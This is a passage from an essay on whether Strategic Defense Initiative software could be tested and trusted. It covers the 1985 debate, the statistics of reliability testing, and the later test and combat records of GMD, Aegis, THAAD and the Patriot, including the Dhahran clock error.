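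McCarthy's best example was the telephone network. When the country changed over to electronic switching, AT&T introduced a program that he estimated at about ten million instructions. He said it worked when the company turned it on, though nobody had ever tested it from end to end. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at AT&T Bell Laboratories, similarly believed that the public network had already demonstrated most of the essential features of a battle management system. But Adams reports that designers and maintainers at the same laboratories told Congress that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, despite rigorous tests. Telephone engineers can also predict their traffic, and a caller who gets cut off can dial again.

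McCarthy's *Statement on SDI* (1985), an unfinished draft from December, accuses the critics of "wishful thinking", saying they were too ready to believe that computer science supported views they held for other reasons. He proposed a survey of past systems to find out how many failures, delays and cost overruns were due to software. His impression, which he admitted came from newspapers, was that hardware caused far more of them. He concluded that the SDI could probably afford to spend extra on its software. The survey was a good idea, and he had found no trace of one in either side's arguments. But it would mostly have covered systems that people could test and repair in use, so a good record would not have shown that the SDI's software would work the first time.

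Twenty years later, in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, Mark Halpern (2005) blamed bugs on what customers are willing to pay for. Halpern, who had worked with software for about fifty years, called it the best-behaved tool people have ever made, since it never wears out, costs little to repair and always gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions. He had paid about $200 for Microsoft Word and guessed that a thoroughly debugged version would cost nearly $2,000, which he doubted he would pay. He argued that a government trying to survive a nuclear attack would pay, and could begin by spending a long time on tools that rule out whole classes of bugs. He even found support in Parnas, who had told an interviewer in 1999 that the biggest gains would come from applying old ideas properly.

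Halpern makes a good case that much bad software is a matter of choice, but his answer to the argument about testing is weaker. He conceded that nobody can test a missile defence in a totally realistic way, and he wrote that software is usually dependable "once some real-world experience is acquired", which is close to what Parnas had said. He took dependability to mean a consistent reaction to given inputs. A program that mistakes a new decoy for a warhead every time is dependable in that sense, and because it is consistent, all its copies would make the same mistake. Halpern's case is stronger for the smaller threat he had mainly in mind, a few missiles, possibly without decoys, from a country such as North Korea or Iran.

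### The debate at MIT

The two sides met in 1985 at MIT, where Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility sponsored a debate on whether anyone could meet the computing requirements of Star Wars. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that nobody could. Danny Cohen, who had chaired the Eastport panel, and Charles Seitz, one of its members, took the other side. Kevin Bowyer of the University of Notre Dame later made a course unit from the recording, which he describes in Bowyer (2002), *“Star Wars” Revisited*. He left out the main talks by Weizenbaum and Cohen because, he explains, the second speaker on each side added less that was new.

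Seitz argued for a hierarchy because engineers understand hierarchies well and this one would match both the flow of information and the physical layout of the defence. He added that it would divide the software into modules, which are easier to build reliably. Parnas repeated the main arguments of his essays and said he wanted the kind of confidence drivers have that their car will start when they turn the key.

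Bowyer thinks Parnas won. He simplifies the debate to Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz answering "We can build it". That may be fair to Seitz's talk, but it is too harsh on the panel's written case, which explained how engineers could test a defence by testing its parts. The problem with that case is that the parts might share faults.

Cohen cited the space shuttle's software as an example of a large, complex system that worked. His panel had noted that errors in the software sometimes delayed a launch but had never affected the critical code for ascent and descent. Parnas answered that NASA can postpone a launch up to the last second, but a president can't ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war.

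The shuttle's record also shows that protection against faults can introduce new ones. Four identical computers ran the same program and voted on critical calculations, and a fifth ran a different program as a backup. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the backup failed to synchronise with the other four 20 minutes before an early launch, which delayed the launch by a day. James Ionson of the SDI office said the SDI's software only had to tolerate faults, and that if this took another million lines of code, "then so be it". The Eastport panel also wanted fault tolerance, but it thought simplicity was the way to make software trustworthy, so it would have had reason to worry about the extra million lines.

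### A shield or a source of doubt

The two sides also disagreed about what the software was for. Bowyer traces the disagreement to two passages in Reagan's speech. Parnas based his requirement for the software on Reagan's call to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Seitz relied more on a later passage, in which Reagan ordered research to "begin" eliminating the threat from nuclear missiles. On Seitz's reading, even a partial defence counts as progress.

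Most defenders preferred the lower goal of an imperfect defence. The Eastport Study Group expected early deployments to fall short of "near-perfect" but to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners less sure of the result. It thought a better system might follow between 2000 and 2010. McCarthy noted that a defence can deter without being perfect, and Halpern wanted one good enough to deter "any rational enemy". The SDI office maintained that neither it nor Reagan had ever aimed for a leakproof shield, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, which cites a July 1987 conversation with Lieutenant General James Abrahamson.

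Officials had a plan for getting useful results from a defence that lets many warheads through. They called it "adaptive preferential defence", and the Office of Technology Assessment illustrated it with an attack on 1,000 military targets. The attacker sends one warhead to each of 500 targets and three to each of the other 500, which makes 2,000 warheads in all. The defence has 1,000 interceptors, and for simplicity each one always hits. If it picks warheads at random, it stops about half of them:

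- Of the 500 targets facing one warhead, about half survive, or 250.
- Of the 500 targets facing three, only about one in eight survives (½ × ½ × ½), or 62, because the defence has to stop all three warheads.

That leaves about 312 targets standing. If the defence instead protects the most lightly attacked targets first, it saves 500 with 500 interceptors and another 166 with the rest, using three for each. More than twice as many survive, though 1,000 warheads still get through. That would be a catastrophe if the targets were cities, but if they were missile silos, an attacker who needed to destroy nearly all of them might decide not to attack.

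The lower goal does not necessarily make the software easier to trust. In this example, the computers have to work out where each warhead is going and then share out interceptors among all the targets, much like the midcourse coordination that the Eastport panel thought would be difficult to test. A failure that stopped the software from sharing out the interceptors would also remove most of the benefit.

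The defenders' strongest point was that deterrence depends on what the attacker believes. Soviet planners might be as unsure as the Americans whether the defence would work. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, argued similarly in 2001 that even a system that did not work properly would make an enemy think twice. The argument holds only if the enemy hasn't found a serious flaw and the United States keeps its own missiles. The defenders therefore had a reasonable case for adding a doubtful defence to the existing deterrent, but they had not shown that the country could rely on a defence instead.

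### The congressional study of 1988

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study the SDI, including whether anyone could meet its software requirements. Parnas and Seitz sat on the advisory panel, although the office alone was responsible for the conclusions. The office delivered a classified report in August 1987 and published an unclassified version in May 1988. Two of the report's nine main findings dealt with software.

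Finding 7 was that there might always be unresolvable questions about the software's dependability. Large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after extensive use and modification. The office saw a "significant probability" that the defence would fail catastrophically in its first and presumably only battle. By catastrophic it meant a loss of 90 percent or more of the system's performance, so that a defence designed to stop 10,000 warheads would stop 1,000 at most. The office gave no figure for this probability, saying only that it was large enough to take seriously. It also thought the system might not pass even the more realistic peacetime tests, and that software engineering was improving too slowly to change this in the foreseeable future.

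Parnas's main argument was that nobody could be confident of success. The congressional office went further and judged that there was a real chance of disaster. It based that judgement on experience with other large systems, including the telephone network, air traffic control, the Safeguard missile defence and Aegis, which defends Navy ships. In Finding 8, it acknowledged that all of them differed significantly from a full-scale missile defence. The United States had written software only for terminal defences. Adding a boost-phase defence would bring in technologies that nobody had tried in battle, and a midcourse defence would probably make the software more complex than any in existence. Programmers would also have to keep changing the system without making a catastrophic failure more likely, and the office had found little evidence of progress on how to do that.

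The congressional office included the SDI office's dissent in Finding 7. SDI officials said that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They pointed out that the United States had deployed both Aegis and the Minuteman, a land-based nuclear missile, without testing either as a complete system.

The defenders were right that armed forces rely on weapons that nobody has fully tested. But each Minuteman missile can fly its course without help from the others, which is the kind of independence that the Eastport panel described. The Minuteman therefore supports the case for a loosely coordinated defence, but not for one that has to coordinate across a continent in midcourse. Aegis is a closer comparison because it is itself a defence. Its combat software had about two million instructions, compared with the ten million lines in the early estimate for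 the SDI. But if Aegis failed in its first battle, the Navy could correct the program before the next one, a chance that the SDI's programmers would probably not have had.

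## How much testing would be enough?

Neither side in the 1985 argument said how much testing would justify confidence in the software. Elementary statistics can provide part of the answer, namely how many successful trials would justify a particular level of confidence and what conditions those trials must meet.

### Why nobody can test everything

The surest method would be to try every possible input. John Shore, who sat on the advisory panel for the 1988 congressional study, considered a program that only adds two numbers in an eight-digit calculator. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, he estimated that testing every input would take about 1.3 billion years at one trial per second. The figure fits if each number can be positive or negative, since that allows about 4 × 10¹⁶ pairs. A computer running a million trials per second would still need about 1,300 years.

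Testers therefore choose a small number of scenarios. Even these can be expensive. Flight tests of the software for the Navy's A-7 aircraft cost about $300,000. If testers pick the scenarios by hand, they learn little from a pass about how the program would handle the others. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. But if testers draw the scenarios at random from everything the program could meet in use, they can estimate, as pollsters do from a sample, how often it would fail in the cases they didn't try.

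The congressional study gave an example of a measure of trustworthiness, based on a suggestion by Parnas. After testing, developers should be able to state that the probability of an unacceptable flaw remaining is below some figure, such as 1 in 1,000. To do so, they would have to know all the possible inputs and internal states, draw at random from both, and recognise a catastrophic result. For a missile defence, they would also have to understand the enemy's weapons and countermeasures and closely simulate a nuclear environment. The measure was new, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that nobody had published any data on it. Parnas had already argued that the SDI's developers could not know the inputs.

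### What a run of successes proves

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of trials, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the next. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes and no failures, testers can rule out any value of p that would have made such a run very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means less than 5 percent, they rule out every p for which

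(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05,

which leaves, at 95 percent confidence,

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that testers still cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 14 percent |
| 100 | about 3 percent |
| 300 | about 1 percent |
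| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 billion | about 1 in a billion |

A system that fails one time in eight has about a 7 percent chance of passing 20 tests in a row, so 20 straight successes don't rule out that failure rate. A single failure among the 20 would raise the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate from about 14 percent to about 22 percent. The same uncertainty affects the Eastport panel's argument about nuclear missiles, since a missile type with a true success rate of only 60 percent would hit its target in at least 16 of 20 tests about one time in 20.

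"95 percent confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing all the trials. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the failure rate is below the limit. Parnas's measure requires more information. If a flaw causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 trials, testers who run about 6,900 trials have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing it. But the chance that the program still contains such a flaw also depends on how likely the flaw was before testing, and testers can't estimate that from the trials alone.

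Each trial of a missile defence has to be a whole battle, because the question is whether the defence would fail in a war. Nobody could stage 3,000 such battles with real missiles, but they could be simulated in about eight years at one a day, or sooner if several computers shared the work. The number of trials is therefore a strong argument against relying on live tests but a weak one against the Eastport panel's plan to rely on simulation. Critics of simulation have to argue instead that the simulated battles might not resemble the real one.

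### Reliability beyond the reach of testing

Some systems need to work far more reliably than 999 times in 1,000. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to a calculation cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). The Department of Defense sets a similarly strict limit for the premature detonation of a nuclear weapon.

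By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to show that a system fails no more than once per billion hours on average. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered a stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running one copy of such a system would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

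Engineers who repair a program after each failure can try to predict its future reliability from the rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program had failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first correction and on fewer than 0.1 percent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years because it would cause failures so rarely.

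Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cited a study of some large systems in which about a third of faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Their best-known result concerns a program that has run for some time without failing. If an observer has no other information about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t after a failure-free period t₀ is

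t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has worked for some length of time has an even chance of working for that long again. After 1,000 hours, it has an even chance of working for another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in 1,000 of working for another million.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that receives inputs very rarely may need little testing time if testers can run it much faster than in real life. In their example, a program that handles one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days. But they warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone has to check whether each answer is right. A missile defence would fight at most one battle in many years, but checking its answers in a simulated battle with thousands of objects could be a large task.

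Littlewood and Strigini thought engineers might still build extremely reliable software, but would not know they had succeeded until it had been in use for a very long time. Parnas reached a similar conclusion, but theirs rests on the scarcity of evidence and would apply to any sufficiently complex design, including one built entirely in hardware. They advised against depending so heavily on software. British nuclear regulators, for example, would not assume that safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate safety mechanisms.

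### Several programs instead of one

The Eastport panel had asked for research into whether programmers who work separately make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on this in 1986. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07 percent of them. Butler and Finelli report that different versions failed on the same input far more often than if their failures had been independent.

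Using different versions still helped. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites a later analysis of the same data by Les Hatton, who found that a majority vote among three versions reduced failures by a factor of five to nine. If the three versions had failed independently, each at the average rate, the factor would have been nearly 500. One reason for the difference, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. A decoy that nobody has seen before could well be such an input.

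Testing can't easily establish that failures are independent, either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about 1,000 times as often as independence would imply. Yet engineers who ran the versions for 100 years would probably never see two fail together.

### Starting from earlier evidence

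The calculations so far mostly leave out what the testers knew beforehand, which Bayesian statistics lets them include. They begin with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and multiply each one by the chance that a system with that failure rate would have produced the test results. They then rescale the products to add up to 1, which gives a new set of probabilities. Good evidence about the design or the developers can therefore reduce the number of tests required, but that number may depend heavily on the prior.

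*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much an assessor's starting assumptions can change the amount of testing needed. An assessor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 successes in a row to be 99 percent sure that the software will handle the next 46 demands. A more cautious assessor specifies only the probability that the failure rate falls in each of three ranges, using the same probabilities as the first assessor, and assumes the worst about where it lies within them. This assessor needs 46,861 successes.

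A strong prior belief that the software is reliable would reduce the testing needed, but that belief needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini considered developers whose method had produced n successful systems out of n. Starting from ignorance, the chance that their next system will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes there is still a 1 in 12 chance of failure. The formula applies only if the new system is similar to the old ones, and nobody had built anything similar to the SDI. Littlewood and Strigini also found that if a program has to run for a million hours, 1,000 hours of testing adds so little evidence that the assessor must practically believe it will run that long before testing begins.

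Additional successful tests can even reduce confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who is fairly sure that a system is reliable but suspects that the tests are not independent. As successes accumulate, the confidence the assessor can justify rises at first and eventually falls, because a very long perfect record gives the assessor reason to suspect that the tests are too easy or that failures are going unnoticed. If the software might have no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of falling, but it may still not reach certainty.

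### Trials that don't count

The zero-failure bound applies only to the conditions from which the testers drew their trials. Let q be the chance that a war brings conditions outside the tests, such as a new kind of decoy, and let f be the chance that the defence fails in those conditions. The overall chance of failure is then

q × f + (1 − q) × p.

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 20 percent and f is 50 percent. If 3,000 simulated battles have shown that p is at most 1 in 1,000, the chance of failure could still be about 10 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which further battles in the same simulator would not reduce. This is the main reason the calculation supports Parnas even though computers can run thousands of simulations. Defenders can answer that good red teams would make q smaller, but the trials don't measure q.

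Shared causes of failure can also make the count of trials misleading. Suppose 100 battle groups run the same program through the same 30 simulated attacks. That produces 3,000 results, but if every group reacts to an attack in the same way, there are only 30 independent trials. Testers can then rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent, instead of those above about 0.1 percent.

Daniels and Tudor think such problems are serious enough that many statistical predictions about software deserve no confidence. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for about 35,000 hours without an error and then failed on the next leap day. They add that any change to the software restarts the count of error-free hours, unless engineers can show that the change does not affect the earlier results. The SDI's programmers would have had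 to change its software throughout its life.

When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they still defended the use of probabilities. They argued that there will always be doubts about the assumptions and evidence behind a claim of reliability, and that probability is the natural way to express them. They rejected the idea of one numerical limit for all software, and acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The doubt had shifted to the simulator and to the "oracle", the method testers use to decide whether an answer is correct.

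Testers can sometimes correct for an unrepresentative set of trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, describes how to sort test cases into classes and weight the results by how often each class should occur in use. If 90 percent of the tests took place in clear weather but the system will spend half its time in fog, the results in fog get more weight. The method works well for weather, because people can measure how often each condition occurs. It helps much less against an enemy who studies the defence and chooses the conditions in which it performs worst.

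### How many alarms would be real?

Early warning raises a further problem, because even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. The following figures are assumptions chosen for illustration and do not describe any actual system:

- A real attack comes once in 100 years, or 36,525 days.
- On any other day, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 10,000.
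- The system detects practically every real attack.

Over 100 years there will be, on average, one real alarm and about 3.65 false ones, so the chance that a given alarm is real is 1/(1 + 3.65), or about 21 percent. Leaders who launched on every warning would be wrong almost four times out of five, even though the system is right on 99.99 percent of days without an attack.

People often overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned of it in 2000 when writing about software that detects intruders in computer networks, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. Leaders could not simply ignore the alarm, either, because it raises the estimated chance of an attack that day from about 1 in 36,500 to about 1 in 5.

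The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of attacks, which nobody knows. With one attack in 1,000 years, about 3 percent of alarms would be real. With the same sensors, 99 percent would be real in a crisis so severe that the chance of an attack on a given day was 1 in 100. History gives little guidance, because even if every year were independent and equally dangerous, sixty years without an attack would be consistent, by the rule of three, with a yearly chance of up to 5 percent. The paper *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats warning signals in this way and identifies the evidence for estimating such probabilities as one of the method's main problems.

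Better sensors would help, but proving they were good enough could take far too long. In the original example, false alarms could occur no more than once in about 3.6 million days if 99 percent of alarms were to be real. To demonstrate that rate at 95 percent confidence, operators would have to run the system for nearly 30,000 years without a false alarm.

Adding a second sensor would improve the system more quickly. Suppose the system raises an alarm only when two sensors agree, and each has a daily false-alarm chance of 1 in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, and more than 99.9 percent of the system's alarms will be real. But if one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, the share of alarms that are real falls to about 73 percent.

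## What have missile-defence tests and wars since shown?

Nobody built the defence that Parnas and the Eastport panel argued about, so the later record can test their forecasts only indirectly. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced a smaller programme against accidental, unauthorised or limited attacks, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Ballistic Missile Defense Timeline*. The SDI office was renamed in 1993, and its successor, the Missile Defense Agency, has developed several systems, all far simpler than the one Reagan asked for. Some have been used in wars. If Parnas was right, they should have performed worse in their first battles than in tests, and improved where programmers could learn from real attacks.

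### Twenty tests in twenty-four years

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the only deployed system meant to defend the whole United States against intercontinental missiles. It has 44 interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. Each carries a "kill vehicle", about 1.4 metres long, that steers into a warhead in space and destroys it on impact. Software on the ground combines data from radars and satellites, helps commanders plan the launch, and sends updates to the kill vehicle in flight.

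The kill vehicle's infrared sensor picks up the warhead only about a minute before impact, as one point of light among others. According to the American Physical Society, the vehicle's computer compares the sensor's data with a stored description of how the warhead should look. Somebody has to write that description before the war, so GMD depends on the kind of knowledge about enemy weapons that Parnas thought nobody could have.

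The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists 12 GMD intercepts in 19 attempts between 1999 and August 2021, but its table shows 11 successful tests and eight failures. The figures agree if the agency counted a 2019 test with two interceptors as two successes and left out a failed 2004 launch that was meant only to collect data. American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) reported GMD's 13th intercept in December 2023. That makes 12 successful tests out of 20, though the American Physical Society counts only 11. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the annual review by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), lists no further attempt up to September 2025.

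GMD has hit its target in 55 to 65 percent of attempts, depending on who counts. The average covers three types of kill vehicle with different success rates. The last four tests, from 2014 to 2023, all succeeded, which is the best evidence that repairs have helped. But four successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of around 50 percent. *Kinetic Energy Kill for Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 2006 Congressional Research Service report published by the Federation of American Scientists, found no conclusive evidence of a "learning curve" in more than two decades of testing.

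The agency gives a cause for each of the eight failures:

| Date | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| January 2000 | The cooling for the kill vehicle's infrared sensor malfunctioned |
| July 2000 | The kill vehicle and booster did not separate |
| December 2002 | The kill vehicle and booster did not separate |
| December 2004 | The interceptor did not launch, because of a "problematic software configuration" |
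| February 2005 | A support arm in the silo did not retract, which triggered an automatic abort |
| January 2010 | The kill vehicle and a system sensor had performance problems |
| December 2010 | The kill vehicle made a guidance error in the final seconds |
| July 2013 | The kill vehicle and booster did not separate |

Only the December 2004 failure was plainly a software fault. Five others look like hardware faults, and the descriptions of the two 2010 failures could fit either. This agrees with McCarthy's impression in 1985 that hardware caused far more trouble than software.

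The 2004 failure came after GMD had officially become available for use in war. President George W. Bush had ordered a first version into service by that year, and the Pentagon had exempted the programme from its usual rule of "fly before you buy" to meet the deadline. The agency's director declared in 2004 that the system had reached "limited defensive operations" with five interceptors in Alaska, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. On 15 December a test interceptor failed to leave its silo, and two months later a silo arm stopped the next test. Both failures came from ordinary mistakes, unrelated to enemy action, of the kind that people find by using a system.

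### What the tests left out

The tests required little of the software. In the first successful intercept, in 1999, data from the test range, rather than the defence's own sensors and battle management, brought the interceptor close to the target, and the kill vehicle then homed in on it. Such a success shows that the kill vehicle can find and hit a target, but it provides no evidence about the software that would run a battle.

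Later tests used more of the system, but planners still scripted them. The American Physical Society lists several ways in which they helped the defence:

- In every successful test, planners chose a time of day when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background.
- When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference.
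- Only two tests used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile.
- No test up to 2021 included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures.
- The defence has never faced several attacking missiles at once.

The agency has fired a salvo of interceptors only once. In March 2019 it launched two about 50 seconds apart at a single target, according to Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*. In a war, commanders would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor has a 60 percent chance of success and failures are independent, the chance that four all miss is only 2.6 percent (0.4⁴). But if the kill vehicles share a design fault, or all mistake the same decoy for the warhead, firing more of them does not help. With 44 interceptors, the defence could fire at only eight to eleven objects before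 running out.

Officials have defended the tests. In 2017, after GMD first hit a target of intercontinental range, the agency's director, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, said the test was realistic and replicated a threat that worried the agency, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. When the physicists criticised GMD, a spokesperson pointed to recent successes, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). These replies have some merit, since a faster target is harder to hit. But neither shows how the software would deal with a decoy that nobody had described to it beforehand.

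Parnas had argued that realistic tests were impossible, which is only partly true of GMD. Safety rules prevent the agency from flying targets along the paths that enemy missiles would take, past the radars that would track them. But the agency could launch two targets at once, or keep the launch time secret from the crew. It has reasons to avoid this, since a test costs $200 million to $300 million and the agency regards a success as a message to other countries that their missiles are losing value. A failure would send the opposite message. By comparison, the Navy test-fires its Trident II missile about five times a year.

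### Simulation in place of flight

Like the Eastport panel, the Pentagon has looked to simulation to make up for missing tests. But its test office, DOT&E, judged the simulations of the whole defence "not adequate to conduct operational assessments" in the fiscal year 2024 edition of *Missile Defense System (MDS)*.

A year later DOT&E reported some progress. Independent reviewers had approved more of the agency's models, but the agency still had no validated model of the debris left by an intercept and no approved model of the Patriot, the Army's defence against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. The agency had also been developing a single digital simulation of the entire defence, but it cut the funding in 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E said that nobody can fully assess how well the defence works without such a simulation.

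The test office also complained, as it had every year since 2021, that enemies were developing new missiles faster than the agency could build targets and models to represent them. More simulation can't easily solve this problem, because engineers need realistic flights to check their models, and the agency often designs flights to demonstrate one new capability rather than to be realistic. In December 2024 the test office rejected the agency's test plan for lack of resources. The agency has since secured money for a ship it needed and plans to offer a chance to test at least every quarter.

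The people who would have to carry out the Eastport plan have had decades to simulate a defence with 44 interceptors, and they still can't measure its effectiveness. This shows that the plan was hard to carry out. It doesn't prove that the plan was wrong in principle, since more money and patience might have produced better simulators.

The test office concludes only that GMD, with the support of all its sensors, has shown it can defend the country against "a small number" of missiles with "simple countermeasures". Northrop Grumman's *A First and Last Flight Test*, an account by one of the main contractors, notes that the system has never been used against a real attack. At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), supporters of the planned Golden Dome, a larger shield, began their case by conceding that the present defence is limited and falling behind more advanced threats.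 The next type of interceptor should have its first flight test in 2029, according to CSIS.

### Aegis and THAAD

Two systems built for shorter-range missiles have better records. By August 2021, Aegis, which fires from Navy ships and a few sites on land, had made 44 intercepts in 55 attempts, or 80 percent. THAAD, a mobile Army system that intercepts missiles just inside or just above the atmosphere, had succeeded in all 16 of its attempts. Sixteen successes in a row still can't rule out a failure rate of about 17 percent.

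The Missile Defense Agency blamed seven of Aegis's 11 failures on interceptor parts, such as a rocket motor or an infrared seeker, and two on operator mistakes. It was still reviewing the other two. It attributed none of the nine it had explained to a software fault as such, which also supports McCarthy's position.

Aegis has also faced harder tests than GMD. In an October 2023 exercise, it faced two short-range ballistic missiles and two drones imitating cruise missiles simultaneously. The following February it hit a medium-range missile that carried countermeasures. In 2020 it destroyed a target of intercontinental range, but conditions were very favourable, and the ship had to move to a better position first. The test office still finds that neither flight tests nor simulations have covered all the missiles or sizes of attack that Aegis is expected to face. The office says much the same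 of THAAD.

### A clock at Dhahran

Combat has exposed different faults from those that stopped tests. The Patriot had hit all six of its targets on the test range before it went to Saudi Arabia and Israel in the Gulf War of 1991. Unlike the test targets, Iraq's Scud missiles broke up as they fell back into the atmosphere, and corkscrewed instead of following a smooth path. In her article for the Federation of American Scientists, Slayton cites an analysis of video recordings which found that the Patriot had missed in at least 28 of 29 attempts.

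The true success rate is disputed. The Pentagon's first reports were very favourable, but the General Accounting Office, which audits programmes for Congress, later found that only 9 percent of the attempts were reliably successful. All six attempts in tests had succeeded, so either of the low figures means that performance fell by more than 90 percent, which the 1988 congressional study had defined as a catastrophic failure.

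The worst single loss came on 25 February 1991, when a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The cause was simpler. The clock in the Patriot battery there had drifted over about 100 hours of operation.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to turn it into seconds. But a computer that works in binary can't store 0.1 exactly. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction (0.000110011…), as one third is in decimals. The Patriot stored numbers in 24 bits and dropped the remaining digits, so its value for one tenth was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours this tiny error had added up:

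- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second
- 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The software used the time to predict where the radar should look for the missile next. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in a third of a second, so the system searched the wrong part of the sky, found nothing, and did not fire.

Testing had missed the fault because the designers expected a battery to run for only a few hours at a time. The clock lost about 0.0034 seconds an hour, so after four hours it was wrong by 0.014 seconds, in which time a Scud moves little more than 20 metres. Restarting the computer set the error back to zero. Even a thousand successful four-hour trials would not have shown how the system would perform after a hundred hours.

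The failure came from a mistaken assumption rather than from an enemy outwitting the programmers. Any engineer who had asked what would happen after four days could have worked out the answer on paper, but nobody asked, because everyone had assumed the question would not arise. Parnas had warned about mistakes of this sort and about the time it takes to repair them. Programmers found the fault during the war and wrote a correction, which reached Dhahran one day after the Scud.

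### Friendly aircraft

The Patriot also fired at friendly aircraft. In 1991 it launched two interceptors at American fighters, which evaded them. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it brought a more advanced version. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later another battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired back and destroyed the radar. Several days later a third battery shot down a US Navy Hornet, killing the pilot.

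A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, looked into the shootdowns and found that the software for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones performed poorly. The crews couldn't make up for this because their displays showed too little about what else was in the air. The system's operation was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained the crews to trust it.

These deaths are harder to excuse than the clock error, since the Army had had twelve years to act on the two near misses of 1991. They also show that use does not correct every fault. When a missile gets through and leaves a crater, everybody wants to know why, but when a fighter dodges an interceptor, the only trace may be a log entry. People in missile defence also tend to treat a false alarm as the less serious kind of error, so they may put less effort into preventing it.

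But the new Patriot did much better against missiles. The Army reported that the system stopped all nine missiles heading for something it was defending. Even allowing for the Army's interest in the result, that is a large improvement on 1991, and it came after engineers had learned from a war what was wrong.

Shootdowns of friendly aircraft need not involve software like the Patriot's. In March 2026 three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and the American command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences. According to later reports summarised by Air Data News, a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot was suspected of shooting them down.

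### Israel and the wars with Iran

Israel's Iron Dome is the best-known missile defence that works. It fires at short-range rockets and is said to disable 80 to 90 percent of them, a claim the Union of Concerned Scientists reports but does not endorse.

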